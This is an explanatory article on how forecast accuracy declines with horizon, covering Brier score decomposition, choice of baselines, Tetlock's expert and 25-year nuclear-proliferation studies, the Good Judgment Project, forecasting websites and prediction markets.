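# How forecast accuracy falls with distance into the future, and how far a superhuman forecaster could see

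## What does it mean to say that forecasts get worse with distance?

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look. Meteorologists predict tomorrow's weather better than the weather in three weeks, and political analysts predict the next election better than the one after it. The time between making a forecast and learning the outcome is called the forecast horizon. How fast accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens matters to anyone who plans for decades, and it affects how useful AI systems could be if they forecast better than people. Much of the question's present form comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who since the 1980s has collected experts' probabilities about world politics and checked them against events. The answer depends on how accuracy is measured, because common measures can give opposite impressions of the same forecasts.

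### Scoring a probability

A commentator who writes that a war "could" break out can never be wrong. One who puts the chance at 90% can be, and a score can record by how much. The most widely used score is the one that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for rain forecasts at the United States Weather Bureau. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the outcome and the stated probability, and square it. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her questions. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale ran from 0 to 2. Halving his figures gives the scale in common use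 for yes/no events.)

Brier's complaint about earlier scoring systems was that they tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed. Squaring the gap removes the temptation. Someone who believes that the chance is p but states q can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and nothing she states can change the first term, while the second disappears only when q equals p. Honesty therefore gives the best expected score. A single result still tells us little, since a forecaster who says 90% ought to be wrong one time in ten.

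### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score mixes together three quantities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about a fifth happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it does not. The last quantity, uncertainty, belongs to the questions and not to the forecaster. It depends only on the base rate, which is how often events of the kind happen in a given period. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the split in 1973, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes it in this form:

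Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

= average of (p − π)² − average of (π − b)² + b(1 − b)

Here p is the stated probability, π is how often the event happens when the forecaster states p, and b is the base rate. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25, when the event happens half the time, and shrinks towards zero as the event becomes very rare or very common. Someone who states the base rate on every question has no calibration error and no resolution, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty.

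Siegert gives an invented example in which calibration error outweighs the benefit of resolution. The true chance of an event is equally likely to be 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55%. A forecaster always states the true chance, except when it is 55%, when she says 100%. Her resolution is 0.029, but that one exaggeration produces a calibration error of 0.034. With a base rate of 30%, the uncertainty is 0.21, so her Brier score is about 0.215, slightly worse than if she had said 30% every time. If she had said 55% instead of 100%, she would have scored 0.181.

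The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert point out that one can always correct calibration statistically afterwards, but that no such correction improves resolution. Resolution takes information, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves in general that being better informed improves this part of the score. A forecaster who knows nothing about the particular cases can still be perfectly calibrated if she knows the base rate. So when a well-calibrated forecaster loses foresight with distance, she loses resolution, and her probabilities for different cases move closer together until they are all the same.

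### Skill, and what counts as chance

Because some questions are easier than others, a raw Brier score says little about the person who earned it. Forecasters of desert weather look excellent. The remedy is to compare the forecaster with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 means perfection, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative number means the baseline did better. In a small example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill was about 0.55. When the baseline is the base rate, Siegert's formula implies that skill equals resolution minus calibration error, all divided by uncertainty.

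The phrase "no better than chance" is ambiguous because its meaning depends on the baseline. It can mean no better than a coin flip, which is a forecast of 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. It can also mean no better than the base rate, or no better than forecasting that nothing will change, which weather scientists call persistence. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, lists all three as reference forecasts and warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill.

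For an event with a base rate of 1%, the coin flip scores 0.25, "nothing will change" scores 0.01, and the base rate scores 0.0099. A forecaster who scores 0.02 on such questions has a skill of 92% against the coin flip. Against "nothing will change" her skill is minus 100%, because her error is twice as large. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one can make her look very good or very bad.

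When events are more common, the baselines' scores are closer together and their ranking can change. "Nothing will change" beats the coip flip only while the base rate stays below 25%. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored 25-year forecasts about which states would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Five of the 42 nuclear questions resolved yes, a base rate of 12%, so "nothing will change" would have scored 0.12 and the base rate 0.105. Nine of the 40 border questions resolved yes, or 23%, so "nothing will change" would have scored 0.225, only slightly better than the coin flip's 0.25.

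The base rate is harder to beat than it looks. Tetlock and colleagues note that their base rate had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often such changes would happen over the following 25 years. A forecaster who does worse than a base rate computed in hindsight may still have beaten every baseline available at the time. The rate also depends on which cases the researcher includes. Adding Iceland and Fiji to the list of possible nuclear powers would lower the rate and improve nearly everyone's Brier score without anyone becoming better at forecasting.

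Estimates of a single distance at which forecasts become worthless depend so heavily on the assumed curve that they are of little use. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav tried to estimate this distance from some 44,000 forecasts on PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists. (niplav calls this distance the "horizon" and uses "range" for the forecast horizon.) Taken together, the forecasts became no better than guessing at 18 years under one type of curve, and at 75 days under another fitted to the same data.

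### How risk adds up over time

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and a later date gives it more chances to happen. If the yearly chance is f, the chance of escaping the event in one year is 1 − f. If the years are independent, the chance of escaping it T years running is that number multiplied by itself T times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

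1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. They describe two shortcuts that mislead people: adding up the yearly risks, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%.

The result of this calculation depends on the years being independent. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 1.9% throughout the century, with equal probability. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one war over the century falls to about 47%, because peaceful years now tend to occur together, in the case where the risk is low. Long-range risk estimates that start from one yearly figure often omit this correlation between years.

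Compounding also distorts the record of accuracy. The table uses invented numbers for an event with an independent 2% chance of happening each year and a forecaster whose skill against the base rate is 20% at every distance.

| Forecast horizon | Chance that the event happens by then | Brier score of "nothing will change" | Brier score of the base rate | Brier score of the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
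| 1 year | 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 10 years | 18% | 0.183 | 0.149 | 0.120 |
| 25 years | 40% | 0.397 | 0.239 | 0.191 |
| 100 years | 87% | 0.867 | 0.115 | 0.092 |

The forecaster's Brier score is twelve times worse at 25 years than at one year, although she is exactly as skilful at both. The score worsens because the event is rare over one year but not over 25. By 100 years her score has improved again, because the event is nearly certain by then and so easy to predict. Someone who plotted only the Brier scores would wrongly conclude that her foresight collapsed and then partly recovered.

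The choice of questions can mislead in a similar way, because people ask different things about next week than about the next decade. It is easier to forecast whether Portugal's border will move within ten years than whether a share price will rise by Friday. niplav therefore made separate comparisons across all forecasts, across questions, and among forecasts on the same question. Across all forecasts, the correlation between distance and Brier score was close to zero on both PredictionBook and Metaculus, a similar but more formal website. Among forecasts on the same question, those made later were generally more accurate. This last comparison is the closest to what people mean when they say that forecasts get worse with distance, because it holds the question fixed, but it cannot show how a ten-year question differs from a one-year question.

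The decline also does not have to be steady. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, calculates how much information the current value of a series carries about its later values. One example is a series with a twelve-step cycle, like monthly figures with a yearly pattern. Its current value carries 0.14 nats (a unit of information) about the next value, almost nothing about the value six steps ahead, and 0.49 nats about the value twelve steps ahead. Similarly, last December's retail sales are a better guide to this December's than June's are.

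### Where the error comes from

If skill really does fall with distance, there are three possible causes. The forecaster may make poor use of the information she has. She may not have gathered all the available information that would have helped. Or the outcome may depend on things that could not be predicted from any information available at the time.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, studied a case in which all of these could go wrong. Researchers had used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict their school grades at fifteen. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the best algorithm's predictions had been far off. A girl they call Lola had a grade average of 3.75, well above the forecast of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly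 neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. Information about that kind of support existed, but the survey had not collected it. Another girl, Bella, did worse than predicted. Her father had died after the last survey, so no questionnaire given when she was nine could have recorded his death.

Lundberg and colleagues split the expected squared error of a prediction into two terms. "Learning error" is the gap between the prediction and the true average for people who look identical in the data. "Irreducible error" is how widely the outcomes of those people vary around that average. For a yes/no event the squared error is simply the Brier score. Their irreducible error still lumps Lola's neighbour together with the death of Bella's father, but one more step separates them:

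expected Brier score = average of (f − p)² + average of (P − p)² + average of P(1 − P)

Here f is the forecast a person states, p is the forecast her own information would justify if she used it properly, and P is the forecast justified by all the information anyone could have obtained at the time. The three terms correspond to poor use of information, missing information, and the uncertainty that would remain even with all the information obtainable at the time.

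In an invented example, an analyst covers many similar countries, and her files justify a 20% chance of a coup in each within the year, but she says 30%. In a quarter of the countries the army has gone months without pay, which is recorded in ledgers she has not seen. The chance of a coup is 50% in those countries and 10% in the rest. Her expected score is 0.17, of which 0.01 comes from poor use of her files, 0.03 from not having the ledgers, and 0.13 from uncertainty that would remain even with them. A perfect reasoner with the same files would score 0.16, which is no better than the base rate, and one who also had the ledgers would score 0.13. These last two figures are limits of predictability, the best accuracy that any forecaster could reach at a given horizon from a given body of information. Here, better information would improve the score more than greater intelligence would, but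 most of the error would remain in either case.

Researchers also divide forecast error in other ways. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) separates error due to insufficient data or models from error due to inherent unpredictability. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of an AI forecaster and in effect divides poor use of information into bias, which is consistent error in one direction, and noise, which is random scatter. The version trained on the Brier score improved mostly by drawing on more relevant information. In a version trained on a logarithmic score, comparatively more of the gain came from reduced noise, so similar improvements in a score can have quite different causes.

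Catt makes the split separately at each horizon, and distinguishes horizons where a better method would help from those where almost no information is left and no method can do much better than the base rate. The part that the present leaves open should normally grow with distance, because more can intervene. Yan and Rahal (2024) observe in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than at the one three elections away. But errors from poor use of information can also grow with distance, for instance when people neglect compounding, so we can't tell from a falling accuracy curve alone what caused the fall.

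Yan and Rahal also object that an error is irreducible only relative to a body of information, and nobody can know whether better measurement would have made some of it reducible. We could calculate the analyst's 0.13 only because the example stipulated what the ledgers contained. For real coups and elections, researchers can only estimate the corresponding figure indirectly.

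## How fast does accuracy fall in the first five years?

Most of the evidence on political forecasts one to five years ahead comes from a single project. Over almost twenty years, Tetlock collected predictions from people who studied politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The typical participant had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. The review also reports that about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not. These percentages combine forecasts at all distances, and the effect of distance was less dramatic.

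### Tetlock's experts

A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. The outcomes might be that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, or that the largest party in a legislature would lose that position, keep it or strengthen it. Each expert answered questions on about seventeen such subjects for four countries, two inside her specialism and two outside it. She also forecast at two distances, which were the next election and the next two elections for questions about elections, and two years and five years for tax rates or inflation.

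*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser's article for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reexamines the book's scores. Tetlock had sorted the forecasts into "short-term" (one to two years) and "long-term" (usually three to five). He scored them on calibration and resolution, which he called "discrimination". The last column of the table uses his rule of thumb that a resolution of 0.01 amounts to predicting about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

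| Forecasts | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the expert's field, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 | 16% |
| Inside the expert's field, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 | 13% |
| Outside the expert's field, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 | 14% |
| Outside the expert's field, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 | 13% |

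When experts forecast three to five years ahead instead of one to two, they lost about a fifth of their resolution inside their own fields. Outside their fields they lost about a tenth, and their calibration improved slightly. The small advantage specialists had at the shorter distance therefore disappeared at the longer one.

The popular account of these results is starker. Tetlock and Gardner wrote in 2015 that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out", and other writers have often repeated the claim. Accuracy fell toward chance without reaching it. Muehlhauser accepts the claim, but he found the drop smaller than he had assumed when he first heard it.

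The experts also had little skill to begin with. Tetlock's rule of thumb implies an uncertainty of about 0.17, which puts the specialists' skill against the base rate at about 2% for one to two years ahead and minus 3% for three to five. For experts forecasting outside their fields, the figures are about minus 1% and plus 1%. At both distances, the experts' probabilities were about as accurate as base rates computed in hindsight. The main problem was poor calibration, which was nearly as bad for next year as for five years ahead. If it had been corrected, the specialists' skill would have been 16% for one to two years and 13% for three to five.

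The comparison is limited because Tetlock could score only the forecasts that had come due when he wrote. He asked about some subjects, such as defence spending, at five and ten years, so the short-term and long-term groups may cover different mixes of subjects. Tetlock and colleagues later added that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and what was being forecast. They also wrote that the book did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, because it had no data directly on that question. The project's 25-year forecasts came due only in 2022.

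### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's two distances are too coarse to show how accuracy changes within the first year, but a later tournament gives some evidence. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had five teams compete to forecast world events. A typical question, given in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone during 2013. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They selected the most accurate volunteers as superforecasters.

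The project's unpublished report on its fourth year included a chart of accuracy by the number of days left before a question closed. The chart used a measure called AUC, for "area under the curve". Each event that happened is paired with each event that did not, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the event that happened. Ties count as half. For example, if a forecaster gave 40% and 20% to two events that happened, and 30% and 10% to two that did not, she ranked three of the four pairs correctly, so her AUC is 0.75.

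A perfect ranking scores 1. A score of 0.5 means the forecaster cannot tell the cases apart, as when she gives them all the same probability and every pair is a tie. AUC ignores calibration, since halving all four probabilities in the example would leave the ranking unchanged. It therefore comes closer to measuring resolution than the Brier score does. Muehlhauser describes AUC as roughly how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. This is only approximate, because the forecaster in the example ranked most pairs correctly without ever going above 50%.

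According to Muehlhauser, who reproduces the chart, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance that far ahead, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. He infers that superforecasters' accuracy might decline "fairly slowly" over longer periods too, but stresses that nobody can know this from the chart.

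That inference is weaker than the chart makes it look. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 344 questions from the first three years stayed open for between 1 and 549 days, 114 on average. Only a minority can have been open 375 days before closing, so the two ends of the chart are based on largely different questions. If the long-lived questions were easier, they would make superforecasters' accuracy look flat even if it was falling. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters at a given distance is safer evidence, as long as the two groups answered similar questions.

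The two projects' results also cannot be joined into a single curve, because their questions were chosen differently. IARPA wanted hard questions and rejected events whose chance seemed to be below 10% or above 90%. Tetlock asked much the same questions about some sixty countries, so his list probably included many safe bets. Without safe bets, forecasters can show much less resolution. This is a likelier explanation than better foresight for why Tetlock's experts showed more resolution at four years than thousands of motivated volunteers did at one.

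Forecasters in the tournament were much better calibrated than Tetlock's experts. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people, excluding superforecasters. On average, these people were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Their confidence and accuracy rose together as each question neared its closing date. Moore and colleagues contrast this with figures from Tetlock's book, where experts were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points on long-term forecasts in their own fields and by about 3 points on short-term forecasts outside them. Unlike the experts, the volunteers had frequent feedback and Brier scores on a public ranking. But they were still overconfident early in a question's life, when they were right no more often on forecasts they were more than 95% sure of than on those they were 86 to 95% sure of.

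### Why distant forecasts can look better

On forecasting websites where users write their own questions, forecasts can appear more accurate the further ahead they look. On PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists, 1,846 people had made 47,548 forecasts with known outcomes by 2021.

| Forecast horizon | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score | Score to expect if calibration were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
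| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column depends only on the probabilities people stated, and it falls as those probabilities move away from 50%. PredictionBook's users were therefore more confident about the distant future than about the coming year, and their scores were better too. When niplav compared whole questions, the PredictionBook questions that took longer to resolve also had slightly better scores, with a correlation of −0.05 that is too consistent to be chance. On Metaculus the correlation was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

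Long-range forecasts probably scored better because people ask easier questions about the distant future. That is more plausible than people being better at predicting five years ahead than five months. niplav doubts another explanation, that the best forecasters made more of the long-range forecasts. The next table uses invented numbers to show how easier questions can make accuracy rise with distance.

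| | Under 1 year | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on hard questions, such as who will win an election | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Brier score on easy questions, such as whether a border will move | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Share of questions that are hard | 80% | 30% |
| Average Brier score | 0.152 | 0.142 |

The forecasters in this example get worse with distance on both hard and easy questions, by 0.06 on each. Their average still improves, an effect called Simpson's paradox, because most of the near-future questions are hard and most of the distant-future ones are easy.

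On PredictionBook, too, users' skill seems to have fallen with distance while their Brier scores improved. Users tended to overestimate how often things would happen, and more so at longer distances. When practised users said 50%, the event happened about 45% of the time if the answer was due within a year, and about 32% of the time if it was more than five years off. Correcting for this at each probability, and weighting by how often users stated it, gives a base rate of roughly 37% for forecasts under one year and 15% for those over five. Always forecasting these base rates would have earned Brier scores of about 0.23 and 0.13. Measured against those scores, users' skill fell from about 30% to zero or slightly below. These figures are rough because the samples behind them do not match exactly, but the fall is too large for rounding to explain.

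On Metaculus, accuracy falls slightly with distance. Across 798 questions, the site's community forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, had a Brier score of 0.151 at distances under one year. It scored 0.167 and 0.169 in the next two groups, which are probably one to two years and over two years, as labeled in charts drawn from the same questions. The published table labels these groups "2–4" and "5–10", which cannot mean years, because Metaculus opened in 2015 and the longest forecast in niplav's copy of its data ran for 1,387 days, less than four years.

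The difference between the two websites may come partly from how the scores were grouped. On Metaculus, a question that stayed open for three years counted in all three groups, once for each stage. The groups therefore share many questions, which limits how much the mix of questions can change from one group to the next.

### Following one question over time

niplav's finding that later forecasts on the same question are generally more accurate rests on a separate straight line for each question, with distance on one axis and the Brier score on the other. Averaged over 557 Metaculus questions, with more weight on questions that had more forecasts, the score worsened by about 0.003 for each extra day of distance. On 849 PredictionBook questions with at least ten forecasts each, it worsened by about 0.0025 a day.

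These slopes are too steep to take literally. At 0.003 a day, forecasters would go from nearly perfect to worse than a coin flip in under three months, and after about a year their Brier score would pass 1, which is impossible. niplav recognises this and attributes it to fitting straight lines. The slope also depends heavily on which questions are included. Before niplav excluded PredictionBook questions with fewer than ten forecasts, the average slope was 1.4 a day, apparently because some questions had only a few forecasts made very close together. The sign of the slope is believable, but its size is not a usable estimate of how fast accuracy falls over one year or five.

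Following one question over time can also mislead, because the remaining chance that an event happens before a deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every day, adding up to 50% over a year, and a forecaster knows this but never learns anything else except whether the event has happened. On 1 January she says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the event still hasn't happened, she says 29% on 1 July and expects 0.21, then says 6% on 1 December and expects 0.05. Her expected score has improved about fivefold since January, although she knows no more about what will happen in December than she did then.

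This affects the Good Judgment Project too. Moore and colleagues note that the only information forecasters gain as a question ages may be that time has passed. Comparing different questions can therefore hide a decline in foresight, while comparing earlier and later forecasts on the same question can exaggerate it.

### Prediction markets

Since 2024, prediction markets have produced far more data than any tournament. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of roughly 70%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on the two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, and measured how calibration changed with the time left until a contract resolved.

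A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Leaving aside any general lean towards yes or no, Le estimates the power to which one must raise the market's odds to match how often events happened. A power of 1 means good calibration, and a higher power means prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi the average power was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 for trades more than a month before, when a price of 70 cents corresponded to a real frequency of about 75%. In political markets the power was 1.73, so 70 cents corresponded to 81%. Le writes that prices for distant events were too close to 50% in every category, but Le's table gives entertainment a power of 0.96.

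Traders and the Metaculus community were both too cautious, unlike Tetlock's experts, who were overconfident at long distances. One reason may be that combining many people's forecasts pulls the result towards the middle. Le suggests that in political markets, large bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel each other out. In either case, the miscalibration reflects how people form and combine probabilities more than how predictable the future is, and anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it.

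Le did not measure how much resolution markets lose with distance, and the longest group in the study is "one month or more". Smaller analyses of Polymarket are hard to interpret because Brier scores depend partly on how uncertain the events are. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* covers 7,661 contracts and finds better calibration closer to the outcome, but its average Brier score of 0.025 is so low that a large share of the contracts must have been close to certain. In Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, election contracts had very low Brier scores because many of them traded near zero or one dollar, yet their prices differed from the real frequencies by about 7 percentage points five months ahead and 3 points on the last day. Basketball contracts were better calibrated, with hardly any calibration error, but had higher Brier scores because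 the games were uncertain.

### What a sound test would need

To measure the decline properly, researchers would fix the questions in advance and have someone other than the forecasters write them. They would ask the same questions at, say, five years, three years, one year and one month before the answer is known. Ideally they would assign forecasters to these distances at random, so that those who forecast early did not differ from those who forecast late. Each question would concern a fixed date or period, such as whether a country will have a coup during 2031. If the question were whether it will have one by the end of 2031, later forecasters would already know part of the answer.

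The study would also compare forecasters at each distance with a base rate available at the time, and it would report resolution separately from calibration. It would need several starting years, because one event can upset many forecasts made in the same year. The pandemic, for example, upset many five-year forecasts made in 2015 on travel, trade and elections, so a hundred such forecasts amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

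Tetlock's original project comes closest to this design, because he chose the questions and asked about the same subjects at more than one distance. Resolution was modestly lower for forecasts three to five years ahead than for those one to two years ahead, and the design makes this result better evidence about the first five years than data from the much larger collections of forecasts on websites and markets. But the project compared only two broad groups of distances, and its experts lacked the training and feedback that later helped volunteers. A better study would be slow, because researchers can't score forecasts until the full period has passed, a problem Muehlhauser notes for forecasts ten or more years ahead.

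## Can anyone forecast ten to twenty-five years ahead?

Very few researchers have collected probability forecasts, waited 25 years and then scored them. The most informative attempt is the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders by Tetlock and colleagues, a side project of Tetlock's work on experts. They say it was never a priority because few people expected to find any skill that far ahead. To give the forecasters a chance of showing skill, they asked only about slow-moving variables, which rarely change within a few years.

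### The 25-year study

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change through secession, force or negotiation. Everyone chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or about a minute per probability.

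Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group counted as proliferation experts, because they said they had worked or published on the subject. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The border changes included South Sudan's secession from Sudan and Russia's seizure of land from Ukraine. The table gives the Brier scores.

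| Subject and forecast horizon | "Nothing will change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | too few events to tell |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33% |
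| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimal places, so the proliferation experts' true skill could be anywhere from 59% to 71% at ten years and from 48% to 57% at 25. On borders, the ranges are 31% to 41% and 11% to 17%. Rounding therefore can't explain the fall between 10 and 25 years on either subject. The non-experts' skill on proliferation was about a third at ten years and a fifth at 25. All these figures slightly understate the forecasters' skill, because the base rate was computed in hindsight.

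The scores are surprisingly good compared with those of Tetlock's main project, in which experts had almost no skill against the base rate even one or two years ahead. The most likely reason is that the questions were different. Experts in the main project forecast elections, economic growth and inflation, which can change within months. A country that will test a nuclear bomb in ten years often already has a weapons programme, and specialists may know a good deal about it. One participant wrote in 1997 that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb, and its first test came nine years later.

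### What the experts got right

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, also reports how well the forecasters ranked the cases, using AUC, the same measure as in the Good Judgment Project's chart. On proliferation, the experts' AUC fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

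The average 25-year forecasts show where the two groups differed on proliferation.

| | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The non-experts put Iraq almost level with Pakistan, while the experts put it far below. When experts gave an event a probability above 50%, at any of the three distances, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the opposite, since specialists have a professional interest in making their subject look dangerous.

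The experts ranked the countries almost as well at 25 years as at ten, but their skill fell from two thirds to a half. Their main weakness at 25 years was giving some countries probabilities that turned out too high, which AUC does not measure. Judging by the averages and spreads in the reply, Iran and Iraq together account for about half of the experts' total error at 25 years.

On borders, the forecasters mostly erred in the other direction. They gave an average probability of only about 40% to the changes that happened within 25 years, and 14% to those that did not. Specialists were no better than anyone else, and slightly worse at recognising which borders would move.

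Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy at every distance, and most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, designed to combine the information that different people hold. It did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters disagreed over the shorter periods partly because they knew different things, but over 25 years mostly because of random error. If so, forecasters have less private information to combine when they look further ahead, but averaging can still improve accuracy by cancelling out their random errors.

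### How few events the result rests on

The five proliferation questions that resolved yes within 25 years concern only India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, because both the 1988 and 1997 forecasts covered them. Pakistan tested shortly after India, in the same year. The evidence that experts can recognise a future nuclear power decades ahead therefore comes from two episodes, one in South Asia and one in Korea.

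Some of the statistics make the sample look larger than it is. According to the reply by Tetlock and colleagues, a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. The 82% comes from a single event, Pakistan's test after the 1997 forecasts, and means that nine of the eleven experts who made forecasts for Pakistan gave it at least 30%. Similarly, the main test of the experts' advantage treats 126 combinations of candidate, year and distance as separate observations, although the same country can appear among them six times.

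The scale was also too coarse for rare events. Forecasters who thought a chance was below 5% had to round it down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. This rounding hardly affects the Brier score, because someone who says 0% when the chance is 4% scores only 0.0016 worse on average. But it means the study cannot show whether anyone could tell a 4% risk from a risk of one in a thousand, a difference that matters a great deal for the worst disasters.

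The base rate is an easy baseline in one respect, because it gives Sweden the same chance as Pakistan. A harder test is a crude rule that gives 50% to each of the five countries that Tetlock and colleagues name as having active weapons programmes (North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya) and to India and Israel, which had already built bombs without declaring them, and zero to every other candidate. Its Brier score at 25 years would have been 0.07, better than the non-experts' 0.08 but worse than the experts' 0.05. The rule benefits from some hindsight, since five of the twelve questions it puts at 50% resolved yes. Even so, most of the non-experts' skill, and a good part of the experts', could have come from knowing which countries were already trying to build a bomb.

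Three of the nine border changes involve Ethiopia, two involve Russia and two involve Serbia, so they too amount to fewer than nine independent events. Whether a border has changed can also be a matter of opinion. When Tetlock and colleagues counted the disputed frontier between China and India as changed, the 25-year score worsened from 0.15 to 0.17. That one question out of 40 moved the score by as much as the forecasters' lead over the base rate, although the recount would also have worsened the base rate's score, to 0.19.

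### If history had gone differently

History happened only once, so a good score may reflect luck. Tetlock and his coauthors therefore rescored the forecasts as if certain events had turned out differently. They asked colleagues which alternatives to the actual history of nuclear proliferation had been at least moderately plausible, and only a nuclear-armed Iran qualified.

If Iran had declared a bomb between 2008 and 2022, the experts' lead over the non-experts would have grown slightly. The experts gave Iran an average probability of 52%, so they would have scored about the same either way, while the non-experts gave lower probabilities and would have scored worse. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also declared bombs, everyone's scores would have been much worse, because hardly anyone expected a Saudi bomb, but the experts would have kept most of their lead. On borders, successful secessions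 by Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would have made the scores slightly worse, but experts and non-experts would still have scored about the same.

Nuclear war would have changed the result far more. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better, with an average of 0.01 against 0.06. If one had occurred by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73, which would have badly damaged their reputation as the better forecasters.

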